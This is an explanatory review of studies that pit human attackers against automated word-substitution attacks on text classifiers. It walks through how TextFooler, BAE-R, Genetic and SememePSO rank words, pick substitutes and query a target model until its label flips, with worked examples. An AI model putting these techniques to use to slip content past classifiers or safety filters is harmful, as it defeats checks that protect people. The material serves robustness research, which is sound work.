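# Comparing human attackers with automated word-substitution attacks on text classifiers

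## What these studies compare, and why people were asked to attack

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate, usually small change to a text that makes the program choose the wrong category, although a human reader would still choose the right one. Researchers mostly write algorithms to find such changes. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, also asked people to find them. Forty-three crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and four attack algorithms changed single words in the same 170 film reviews, and a separate group of people judged the results.

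One of these reviews recommends its film as a cure for sleeplessness and calls it "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" (the texts are in lower case and have no apostrophes). The classifier correctly labelled the review negative. The human attacker replaced "dullest" with "simplest". Among the algorithms, TextFooler chose "neatest", SememePSO chose "deepest" and BAE chose "liest". After each of these attacks, the classifier labelled the review positive. The fourth algorithm, Genetic, kept "dullest" but changed many other words, and failed to change the label.

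| Who changed the review | Word in the place of "dullest" | Words changed in the full review | Classifier's label | Sentiment, 1 (very negative) to 5 | Naturalness, 1 (very unnatural) to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original) | dullest | 0 | negative | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| A person | simplest | 7 | positive | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| TextFooler | neatest | 1 | positive | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| SememePSO | deepest | 1 | positive | 1.0 | 4.3 |
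| BAE | liest | 1 | positive | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Genetic | dullest | 14 | negative | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The classifier under attack is the *target model*. Here it was RoBERTa, a language model that Mozes and colleagues had trained further on reviews from the film site IMDb, after which it labelled 93.8% of unseen reviews correctly. For every text it returns a label and a *confidence*, the probability it assigns to that label. For another review in the study, which calls a documentary dreadful and boring, the label was negative and the confidence was 99.76%. An attacker can use the confidence to judge whether a change helped. If a new word lowers it to 70%, the label is still negative, but the attacker is closer to changing it. Each run of the target model on a text is a *query*, so checking the prediction after swapping a word takes one query. Attackers who can see only these outputs, and not the model's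 parameters or gradients, have *black-box access*.

An attack is usually counted as successful when the target model misclassifies the altered text. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked texts for which this happens. It ignores what the change did to the text, so a stricter measure is also needed. The *valid success rate* is the share of attacked texts that fool the model and, according to human *raters*, keep their correct label. If an attacker alters ten reviews and fools the model with six, but raters find that the edits changed the sentiment of two of those six, the attack success rate is 60% and the valid success rate is 40%.

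The review about taking a nap shows why the label has to be checked separately from the meaning. The phrase "one of the neatest movies" reverses the meaning of its sentence, yet raters gave that version the lowest possible sentiment score, so the label didn't change. Presumably the praise reads as sarcasm because the rest of the review is about napping. Only three or four people rated each text on average, so the gap between 4.0 and 4.3 for naturalness means little. The human attacker's success can't be credited to "simplest" alone, because six other words had also changed, including "boggles", which became "amazes".

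### Why a text attack needs human judges

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where validity is rarely in question. An attacker can shift the values of many pixels so slightly that a viewer sees the same picture, and its correct label stays the same. A word cannot be changed by such a small amount. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot and Sharma, 2018) pointed out that the image approach does not carry over to language, because a reader can see every change.

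So text attacks need some other guarantee that the correct answer hasn't changed. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), an attack loses its purpose if the edit also changes the output that the model should give. Suppose an attacker changes "dullest" to "best" and the naps to standing ovations. The target model then correctly switches from negative to positive.

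Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sorted the requirements into four constraints and illustrated them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. A version full of misspellings and stray symbols breaks the constraint on overlap, which limits how much the characters may differ from the original. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the constraint they call non-suspicion, because a reader may suspect that someone has tampered with the line.

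Which of these constraints matter depends on the attacker's situation. Morris and colleagues mention that people who download an illegally shared PDF know someone has altered it and don't care, as long as they can read it. Even the constraint on meaning is only a proxy, because a study of classifiers needs the correct label to stay the same. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In film reviews, a substitution that keeps the meaning usually keeps the label too, though "neatest" shows that a substitution can also change the meaning without changing the label.

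### The doubt about published attacks

Researchers published several algorithms that they claimed met these requirements, and they reported very high success rates. Morris and colleagues tested two of them, TextFooler and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, on 1,000 examples from each of their datasets. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning of a passage, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. Judges shown a shuffled mix of real and altered sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In one failed example, a review in which a cast and director "deliver a riveting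 and surprisingly romantic ride" came back with "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

They then rebuilt TextFooler as TFAdjusted, which rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. It also required the new words and sentences to be more similar to the originals, with thresholds set at levels where human judges on average agreed, or came very close to agreeing, that the meaning was preserved. They kept the same search procedure. The attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDb reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. It fell by more than 70 percentage points on each of the five datasets.

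Morris and colleagues concluded that, under these constraints, language models are relatively robust to the synonym attacks of the time, but their follow-up test suggests some caution about treating the drop in success rates as proof that valid attacks barely exist. Removing only the grammar check raised success rates by less than two points, while removing only the similarity rule for single words brought them back up to between 53% and 87%. Most of the drop therefore came from one numerical threshold. TextFooler had accepted word pairs with a similarity of 0.5, measured on numerical representations of the words, and TFAdjusted required 0.9. A threshold high enough to exclude bad replacements will probably exclude a number of good ones too, because the measure doesn't take into account the sentence in which a word appears.

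TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic algorithm's because its constraints were looser. When Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, the genetic algorithm did slightly better (12.0% against 10.6% under strict constraints, 95.0% against 91.1% under loose ones). Comparisons between people and algorithms can be skewed in the same way, since an attacker who changes the text more freely will fool the model more often.

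Later studies give little sign that the problem has gone away. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants judged over 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. They identified 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered, though that figure has to be compared with how often such readers suspect unaltered texts. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate above 99% for its attack, but when evaluators checked a sample of the outputs, only 7% preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. This is an unfavourable case for word substitution, because the algorithm may also delete words and nearly all the checked samples came from attacks on a specially hardened model, but these conditions seem unlikely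 to explain the whole gap between the attack's success rate and the share of outputs that kept their meaning.

Mozes and colleagues asked whether valid word-level attacks are routinely possible, a question Morris and colleagues had left open. An algorithm's failure can't settle this, because the algorithm searches only the replacements that its word lists and similarity scores allow. A fluent speaker can draw on a whole vocabulary and judge directly whether a word fits. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) gave much the same reason for using human attackers in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, saying that the earlier findings had made it unclear how feasible natural and grammatical adversarial examples are.

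A human attacker's success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a person edits a text so that it fools the model and raters accept the result, a valid attack on that text exists, whatever thresholds are chosen. If the person fails, the text may be safe, or the person may have been tired, unpractised or short of attempts. People told to preserve meaning also may not do so. In the 2021 experiment, raters found that the human attackers' successful edits changed the sentiment more often than the algorithms' did.

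### Editing a given text and writing a new one

People had already been deliberately fooling language models for some years, but mostly under much freer rules. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) had trivia enthusiasts write entire questions for Quizbowl, an American quiz competition, while an interface showed them a question-answering system's current guesses. In their worked example, the answer is Johannes Brahms, and the system guesses correctly when a clue names Karl Ferdinand Pohl. It guesses Chopin after the writer replaces Pohl's name with his post as archivist of the Vienna Musikverein and adds a detail about a disputed theme.

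Other projects fix part of the input and leave the decisive part to the writer. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the writer receives a passage and a target label, and invents a statement. Depending on the label, the statement must follow from the passage, contradict it or do neither. One passage reports the assassination of a Mexican journalist. The writer's statement that another individual "laid waste to" him follows from the passage, but the model missed this. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), people received a passage, wrote a question about it and marked the answer. In both projects, other people checked the results to make sure that the model, not the example, was at fault.

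*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presents a web platform for collecting such material, and one of the platform's tasks comes closer to word substitution. Workers edit a sentence from a real review until it fools a sentiment model. But as *DynaSent* (2020) explains, they first choose which label the finished sentence should have, and it need not be the original label. A worker could turn a complaint into praise and score a point if the model still classified it as a complaint. A word-substitution study would not count this edit as a success, because it changes the correct label.

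The freer tasks are good at exposing what a model doesn't understand, which is largely their purpose, but their results can't be compared directly with those of a word-substitution algorithm. When a person and an algorithm start from the same review, each either flips its label or doesn't, and an easy review is easy for both. A newly invented question about Brahms has no counterpart in the algorithm's output. It also has no original version, so nobody can count how many words changed or measure how much less natural the text became, and only the writer vouches for its correct label until others confirm it. Most importantly, the writer can do things that the algorithm can't, so if people fooled the model more often, the reason might be their skill or just their freedom. Mozes and colleagues had their participants write adversarial reviews from scratch as a warm-up, and the model misclassified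 80% of these, compared with 49% of the reviews in which participants could only swap words and had to preserve meaning and grammar.

For this reason the 2021 study held people to the algorithms' restriction, letting them replace single words but not add or delete any. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) let attackers rewrite a given statement as they liked, provided they kept its meaning and stayed within 20 words of its original length. A word-substitution algorithm can't rewrite text this way, but a language model can, and the study gave one the same instructions as the people and statements from the same pool.

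A study of the constrained kind has four steps. Researchers first choose texts with known labels, preferably ones that the target model classifies correctly, since there is no need to attack a text it already gets wrong. People and algorithms then attack the same texts, and the researchers keep one version from each attempt. Mozes and colleagues kept the first version that changed the model's prediction or, if none did, the version that most reduced its confidence in the correct label. Next, raters who took no part in the attacks judge these versions alongside the originals. Finally, the researchers compare how often each attacker fooled the model, how often the text kept its correct label and still read naturally, and how many word changes and queries each attacker needed.

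## How automated word-substitution attacks work

Mozes and colleagues took all four attack programs from TextAttack, an open-source Python library, and ran them with the default settings, except that they used a faster version of Genetic. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes the library, which reproduces 16 published attacks by dividing each into the same four parts.

The *goal function* tests whether an altered text has fooled the target model and scores how close it came. In the 2021 experiment, any wrong label counted as success, and the score depended on the model's remaining confidence in the correct label. The *transformation* produces possible changes, such as a list of substitutes for one word, regardless of their quality. The *constraints* remove changes that break a rule, such as the rule that an adjective may replace only another adjective. The *search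 method* determines which words to change, in what order, and which changes to keep. In these four attacks, only the goal function queries the target model, while the word lists and filters run on the attacker's own computer.

A classifier in the TextAttack paper labels the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. The transformation generates "spotless" as a substitute for "perfect", and the substitute meets the constraints. The search method then tries it, and the goal function detects that the label has changed to negative, with 100% confidence.

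None of the four attacks changes the same word twice or alters *stop words*, which are very common words such as "the" and "was". In TextAttack, TextFooler's list of stop words also includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one of those words.

### TextFooler

TextFooler starts from the observation that a few words account for most of a classifier's decision. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, find these words by deleting each one in turn. The importance of a word *w* is the confidence lost when it goes:

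*I(w)* = confidence in the correct label on the full text − confidence in the correct label without *w*

If deleting the word changes the label, the formula also adds the new label's gain in confidence. With only two labels, this gain equals the original label's loss, so the score doubles. The score is a form of word saliency. Mozes and colleagues showed their human attackers a similar score, calculated by replacing each word with a token unknown to the model instead of deleting it.

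Much of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words. The full attack cut the accuracy of a classifier built on the language model BERT from 86.0% to 11.5% on sentences from film reviews. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

TextFooler then takes the most important word and looks for replacements in a *word embedding*, which represents every word as a list of numbers (a vector) so that related words have vectors pointing in similar directions. Words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts, so an ordinary embedding may place them close together. TextFooler therefore uses a *counter-fitted* embedding, which pushes synonyms together and antonyms apart. It takes up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours and keeps those with the same part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, compares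 the result with the original using a *sentence encoder* (a network that turns whole sentences into vectors), and drops the candidate if the two are too different.

TextFooler uses one query to test each remaining replacement. If any of them change the label, it chooses the one among those whose text is most similar to the original, and the attack ends. If none do, it keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most, if any lower it, and goes on to the next word in the ranking. This kind of search is called *greedy* because it takes the best step available and never reconsiders it.

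### A nine-word example

In a made-up example, a target model labels the review "the plot was dull and the acting felt lifeless" as negative, with a confidence of 0.97. Getting this confidence takes one query. TextFooler then deletes each of the nine words in turn, which takes nine more.

| Deleted word | the | plot | was | dull | and | the | acting | felt | lifeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
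| Confidence without it | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Importance | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

"Dull" ranks first and "lifeless" second. The published algorithm removes stop words only after the ranking, so the four queries used to score "the" (twice), "was" and "and" are wasted.

Suppose the embedding candidates for "dull" are "boring", "drab", "bland", "blunt" and "dullness". The part-of-speech filter removes "dullness" because it is a noun, and the sentence encoder removes "blunt". TextFooler queries the classifier with the remaining three. None of them changes the label, so it keeps "bland", which lowers the confidence most, and moves on to "lifeless", which also has three candidates left after filtering.

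| Replacement tried | Similarity to the original word | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| dull → boring | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| dull → drab | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| dull → bland (kept) | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| lifeless → listless | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| lifeless → inanimate (kept) | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| lifeless → subdued | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Both "inanimate" and "subdued" change the label to positive. "Subdued" lowers the classifier's confidence in the negative label further, but when several words change the label, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. The sentence encoder gives the version with "inanimate" a higher similarity score, so the attack ends with "the plot was bland and the acting felt inanimate".

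The total is 1 + 9 + 3 + 3 = 16 queries, nine of them for the ranking. In general, the attack uses one query for the original text, about one per word for the ranking, and up to 50 for each word it tries to replace. On long texts, most queries go to replacements. Jin and colleagues counted an average of 1,134 queries for IMDb reviews of 215 words, so the ranking took roughly a fifth.

### BAE-R

An embedding gives a word the same neighbours in every sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a list of synonyms for "poor" may include "broke". Their attack instead gets its candidates from a masked language model, which has learned to fill in blanks using the surrounding words. Some variants of BAE also insert words, but Mozes and colleagues used BAE-R, which only replaces them.

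Like TextFooler, BAE-R ranks words by deletion and searches greedily, but it gets its candidate replacements from BERT. It blanks out the word under attack and takes the 50 words to which BERT assigns the highest probability in that position. It then filters these by part of speech and with a sentence encoder, and queries the target model with the remaining candidates. BERT's vocabulary includes fragments of words, which probably explains how BAE replaced "dullest" with "liest" in the review about naps.

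BAE-R's output usually reads better than TextFooler's. Garg and Ramakrishnan used both to attack the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises". TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", and BAE-R produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". Their raters gave BAE-R's texts about 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 for TextFooler's.

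But a word that fits the gap may not mean the same as the word it replaces. For "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad". Counter-fitted embeddings place such opposites far apart, while BAE-R relies on the sentence encoder alone to filter them out, and the encoder is an imperfect measure of similarity. When Garg and Ramakrishnan let the attack insert words as well as replace them, the encoder's similarity scores went up, but human ratings mostly went down.

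### Genetic and SememePSO

Genetic, the attack by Alzantot and Sharma, picks words at random instead of ranking them, favouring words with many close neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. In its basic step, it takes the chosen word's eight nearest neighbours, discards any that are too distant, and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words. It then queries the target model with each of these and keeps the one that most raises confidence in the wrong label.

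The algorithm applies this step to the original text 60 times to create a population of 60 variants. If none of them fools the target model, it creates a new generation. The best text carries over unchanged. To fill each remaining place, the algorithm randomly picks two parents, favoring texts that came closer to fooling the model. It creates a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, then applies the basic step to the child. In one of Alzantot and Sharma's examples, a review contains the phrases "terrible acting" and "terrible choice of actors". If one parent has "horrific acting" and the other a "horrifying choice", a child can inherit both changes. The search stops at the first success or after 20 generations. An attempt fails if no text fools the model by then or if it changes more than 20% of the words.

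Breeding clearly raises the success rate. Alzantot and Sharma fooled their sentiment model on 97% of reviews with a population of texts, but on 52% when they applied the basic step greedily to a single text. Breeding also takes many queries, as the first generation alone can require 240 (60 texts with four candidates each). In a like-for-like comparison by Morris and colleagues, the genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries as the greedy one. Because the genetic search chooses words at random, it can also miss a decisive one, such as "dullest" in the review about naps.

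The faster version in the 2021 experiment differs slightly from the original attack. It uses a quicker language model that can consider up to five words of context, and it compares each replacement with the original word instead of the latest substitute. Morris and colleagues expected these stricter rules to lower the success rate. On IMDb reviews, their version fooled a model 73.0% of the time, compared with the 97.0% that Alzantot and Sharma had reported for a model of the same general type. The stricter rules may therefore partly explain Genetic's modest result compared with human attackers.

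SememePSO, from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), accepts substitutes that match the original word in part of speech and sememes. *Sememes* are the smallest units of meaning, and the HowNet dictionary breaks words down into them. "Boy" might break down into human, male and young, which would make "lad" a possible substitute.

It searches using *particle swarm optimisation*. In the standard method, a swarm of particles moves through a space of possible solutions. Each particle can wander but tends towards the best position it has found and the best found by the whole swarm. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024), which uses the same search with a different source of substitutes, explains how this applies to text. Each position is a complete candidate text and each word is one dimension, so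 a particle moves towards a better text by copying some of its words.

TextAttack's version of SememePSO has no similarity threshold and no limit on the number of candidates. It also merges three substitute lists that the original attack kept separate, so more substitutes are available. These features may help explain why it fooled the target model on every review in the 2021 experiment.

### How a threshold decides what counts as a synonym

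The default settings in the TextAttack paper differ a great deal from one attack to the next.

| | TextFooler | BAE-R | Genetic (faster version) | SememePSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of substitutes | Counter-fitted embedding | BERT's guesses for a blank | Counter-fitted embedding | HowNet sememes |
| Candidates per word | 50 | 50 | 8 | No limit |
| Word similarity | Cosine of at least 0.5 | No rule | Distance of at most 0.5 | No threshold |
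| Grammar or context | Same part of speech, or noun for verb | Same part of speech, or noun for verb | Language model | Same part of speech |
| Sentence similarity | At least 0.84 (angular) | At least 0.94 (cosine) | No rule | No rule |
| Share of words changed | No limit | No limit | At most 20% | No limit |
| Search | Greedy, by importance | Greedy, by importance | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm |

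*Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. TextFooler's minimum of 0.5 accepts any two words whose vectors are up to 60 degrees apart, while the 0.9 that Morris and colleagues chose for their stricter TFAdjusted allows only about 26 degrees. Genetic's 0.5 is instead a maximum distance, which Morris and colleagues equate to a cosine of 0.75. TextFooler and Genetic therefore accept different words as synonyms, even though they use the same kind of embedding.

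In the nine-word example, the target model stays the same while the threshold changes. At 0.5, all six replacements pass and the attack succeeds. At 0.7, "bland", "inanimate" and "subdued" are ruled out. TextFooler would have to use "drab" and "listless", then move on to "acting" and "plot", where substitutions can lower the model's confidence only a little further. At 0.9, the only candidate left is "boring", which makes the model more confident that the review is negative, so the attack fails.

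Jin and colleagues report a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.7, but according to comments in TextAttack's code, their released program and some test results show that it was 0.5. The program also left out a division by π when it calculated sentence similarity, according to the same comments. TextAttack corrects for this with a limit of 0.84, which allows an angle of about 29 degrees between two sentence vectors. TFAdjusted required a cosine of at least 0.98, or an angle of at most about 11 degrees. For BAE-R, Garg and Ramakrishnan report a minimum sentence similarity of 0.8, but TextAttack uses 0.94.

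A filter limits an attack more when it rejects more substitutions. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence filter from TextFooler, the BERT classifier's accuracy under attack on IMDb reviews fell only from 13.6% to 11.2%, so the filter had been stopping few attacks. When Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's much stricter sentence filter, the attack's success rate on IMDb rose from 13.9% to 45.0%.

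TextFooler's sentence filter is also looser than its threshold suggests, because it compares each new version with the previous one, not the original. Ten replacements can each pass the test and still add up to a large change. TextAttack skips the test on texts of fewer than 15 words, so "blunt" in the example would have remained a candidate and required another query.

A success rate for one of these attacks therefore means little unless the thresholds are reported with it. The program only makes substitutions that meet its threshold, but a similarity score of 0.5 between counter-fitted word embeddings does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

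### Newer attacks

BeamAttack, a 2025 attack by Fazla and colleagues, is named after *beam search*, which keeps several promising versions of a text at each step, while a greedy search keeps only one.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a more recent genetic attack built within TextAttack. It differs from Genetic mainly in how it finds substitutes. GAversary removes a random word and uses up to four words on either side to estimate the vector of a word that would fit the gap. It takes the words nearest to this estimate as candidates and keeps the one that moves the target model furthest towards the wrong label. When the attack combines two altered texts, each replacement has a 50% chance of passing to the new text. GAversary has no part-of-speech filter or similarity threshold.

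Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, an attack from 2021. On sentences from film reviews, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 59.8% under A2T, 36.5% under BAE and 19.5% under GAversary. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T, and used more queries than either.

This result is weaker than it looks. An attack without similarity constraints should beat attacks that have them, and GAversary also changed more words. A2T ranks words by the target model's gradients, so it isn't a black-box attack like the other two. The comparison omits TextFooler, SememePSO and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and Sharma, which are the obvious competing attacks. GAversary's figures imply a success rate of about 77%. Six years earlier, Morris and colleagues had reported 88.7% for TextFooler and 92.7% for SememePSO on the same dataset,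 also with a BERT classifier supplied by TextAttack.

No human raters judged GAversary's outputs, and the printed examples vary in quality. It replaced "tears" with "crying", a close match in meaning, but it also replaced "dramatic" with "whopping". It even changed "the" to "per", although the method is supposed to leave stop words alone. The paper also reports its settings inconsistently. The text describes a population of 60 and no improvement after 20 generations, while the table lists a population of 20 and a maximum of 30 generations.

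Singh and colleagues suggest larger language models, such as LLaMA and Mixtral, as a future source of substitutes, though these would require more computation. Such a model could handle only the transformation step. The researcher would give it the whole review, mark one word, and ask for replacements that keep the sentiment, while keeping TextFooler's ranking, filters and greedy search. This would address the main weakness of BAE-R, since an instruction-following model can take into account the original word as well as the text around it. Alternatively, the language model could carry out the whole attack, including choosing which words to change, as a human attacker does. Comparing the two versions could show whether any advantage came from better substitutes or from better choices about which words to replace.

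### Which baselines a new human study should include

Any new study should include TextFooler, because it allows a comparison with the 2021 results and takes little compute. Researchers should run it at least twice, with the default thresholds and with those of TFAdjusted, and have raters judge both sets of outputs. With only one setting, readers couldn't tell whether people had outperformed the algorithm or only its word list.

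The most important addition is a language model that proposes substitutes in context. People consider the whole review when they choose words, and none of the four 2021 baselines does this well. BAE-R comes closest and is worth keeping as an older baseline that uses the same idea.

One population-based search is enough, and SememePSO is the better choice because it succeeded so often. It should run under the same similarity constraints as the other attacks, which TextAttack's design makes easy. Otherwise, a high success rate could come from either the swarm search or the missing constraints. Running time shouldn't be an obstacle on a set as small as the one in the 2021 experiment. Morris and colleagues found that Genetic and SememePSO took over four days on 1,000 IMDb reviews, so 170 reviews would take over 16 hours at that rate. There is little reason to add GAversary until someone has tested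 it against TextFooler under equal constraints and had people rate its outputs.

A version of TextFooler that replaces randomly chosen words would also be a useful baseline. Jin and colleagues showed how much weaker the attack becomes without its ranking of words by importance, and the same test could show how much people gain from knowing where to edit. If human attackers did no better than an attack that replaced random words with good synonyms, their skill would lie in finding replacements rather than in spotting the words that matter to the model.

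## Recruiting, screening and paying human attackers

The success rate of human attackers depends on who is recruited, so researchers have to decide at recruitment whose ability they want to measure. They might want to know how often an average adult could fool the target model, how often a trained worker could, or whether anyone could.

To find out what an average adult can do, researchers need a broad sample, and they have to keep the people who fail. If they drop the weakest third after a practice round, the success rate of the rest will overstate what an average adult can do. The same selection is fine in a study of trained workers, as long as the researchers report how many people they turned away. The best people available are the relevant group for a company worried about a determined attacker, and for anyone asking whether valid word-level attacks exist at all.

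Finding the best possible attack also requires giving each text to several people. In the 2021 experiment, Mozes and colleagues gave each review to only one person, and these attempts fooled the model 49% of the time. If all the reviews were equally hard and five people had tried each one independently, at least one of them would have succeeded on about 97% of the reviews (1 − 0.51⁵). But if half the reviews were impossible and the other half easy, five people would have done no better than one. We can't distinguish these cases using the 2021 data, so although the 49% fairly describes single attempts by these workers, it is a poor guide to how many of the reviews a person could have attacked successfully.

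### The 2021 crowdworkers

Mozes and colleagues recruited their 43 attackers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork website. Workers had to be in Canada, the US or the UK, to have completed more than 1,000 tasks successfully, and to have an approval rate above 98%. After three preparatory tasks, each attacker worked on four reviews under the full set of rules. Technical errors eliminated two of the 172 results, leaving 170.

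These filters mostly test reliability. A high approval rate shows that earlier clients accepted a person's work, but that work could all have been labelling photographs. The country requirement is a rough stand-in for fluent English. Neither filter tests vocabulary, which presumably matters a lot for finding a substitute for a word like "dullest". The 43 attackers were therefore experienced online workers with a little training, and they are unlikely to represent either average adults or the best attackers available. They may also have been more practised than the 2021 paper suggests. In their 2022 paper, Mozes and colleagues mention that participants had to have taken part in a similar language-processing study, a requirement that the earlier paper does not list.

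For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues used nearly identical filters but added a test of the work itself. Of the 1,386 people who completed a training and qualification task, 752 passed. The researchers kept checking a sample of each worker's output, for example 11 tasks from someone who had done 100. Ninety-nine workers fell below an 80% pass rate, so they lost the qualification and the researchers discarded all their work. Bartolo and colleagues also tried restricting the work to people with Mechanical Turk's "Master" status. This made no substantial difference to quality, and work came in almost 90% more slowly.

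A word-substitution study could use a similar test, with a few practice reviews and a check that the edits don't change each review's label. The results would then describe people who pass the test, in this case about 54% of those who completed the task.

Mozes and colleagues paid each attacker USD 12.40 for a session they expected to take less than an hour. The final task alone took 111 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 120 minutes. At that average, the pay was about USD 6.70 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of USD 7.25, even without counting the time spent on the three preparatory tasks.

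The recorded time may include breaks, though, and a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that a few very long sessions raised the average. The typical worker probably earned more per hour than the mean time implies, but we can't tell how much more without the median or a measure of active time. Underestimating how long the task takes is unfair to workers and can also affect the results. People who find that a one-hour job is taking two have a good reason to rush the remaining reviews, and a hurried attacker will probably settle for the first word that changes the model's confidence. A pilot with a timer that stops when the worker is inactive would give a better basis for setting the pay.

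### Do experts do better?

Mozes and colleagues also gave the final task to academic researchers with experience in natural language processing. These experts fooled the model less often than the crowdworkers did. The 2021 paper doesn't report their success rate or how many took part.

Expertise may not help with word substitution, or the experts may have followed the rules more strictly than the crowdworkers. Only 58% of the crowdworkers' successful edits kept the original sentiment, so roughly 28% of their attempts were both successful and valid. If the experts had fooled the model on just 35% of the reviews but kept the sentiment in 90% of those cases, their valid success rate would have been about 32%, making them the better attackers. Without ratings of the experts' texts, we can't tell which explanation is right.

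Experts did well in a freer task the following year. *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), from the Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC) Workshop, gives the rules for a competition in which teams wrote questions about short passages and tried to make a question-answering model choose the wrong part of the passage. Each team could practise against the model without limit before submitting 100 official questions over about three weeks in May. An expert then checked the questions, and the organisers ranked the teams by the share of their questions that were valid and fooled the model.

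Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, describe the entry of a team of linguists and computer scientists from the University of Texas at Austin, who fooled the model with 62% of their questions. According to one passage, the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked which venue hosted the show on June 13, 1935. The right answer is the Hillsboro Theatre, but the model matched the day and month and chose the Dixie Tabernacle.

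The 62% attack success rate was provisional when the team reported it. The abstract in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* still describes the team's first place as "pending validation", so the rate may include questions that the expert validator later rejected.

The linguists' 62% success rate doesn't show that they are better attackers than the crowdworkers, who reached 49%, because the linguists wrote whole questions. They could add misleading details, ask for arithmetic with dates, or write sentences that readers have to parse twice. The team also skipped passages that looked unpromising and wrote several questions about promising ones. A word-substitution attacker who could skip the hardest reviews would have a higher success rate too. Up to about ten people also worked together on a single question.

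A second expert team in the same competition did less well. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) reports the results of its three members, who had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They counted 45 clear successes among their 100 questions, plus ten that they considered successful but the platform's scoring had missed. They also skipped some passages and did not record how many. The gap between two expert teams attacking the same model under the same rules suggests that "expert" is too broad a category to predict success.

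Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that having more people in the room led to more success. Romero Diaz and colleagues measured this and found that one person working alone fooled the model with 21 of 49 questions, two people with 19 of 37, and three people with 5 of 14. Each success took about 26 minutes of combined working time for one person, 46 for two and 74 for three. The samples are small and the groups' members changed between sessions, so these results don't show that groups are worse. But a study that compares people with algorithms should have people work alone, or treat each group as one attacker and report its total working time.

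Practice may matter more than a degree. In Romero Diaz and colleagues' sessions with a single person, the success ratio rose from 0 in the first session to 0.44, 0.50 and 0.61 in the next three. If attackers on film reviews improve at a similar rate, a study that gives each person four reviews will mostly measure how beginners perform. The best way to study expertise would be to give crowdworkers, language researchers and practised attackers the same reviews and the same amount of practice, and compare their valid success rates.

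### What different payments reward

Mozes and colleagues paid workers a flat rate for finishing the task and describe no bonus for fooling the model or keeping the sentiment. Apart from pride and the wish to avoid a rejection, workers had no reason to look for a better word once they had made the minimum number of edits. The screen showed them whether the model's prediction had changed, but nothing showed them whether a reader would still see the same sentiment. This may partly explain why so many of their successful edits changed the sentiment.

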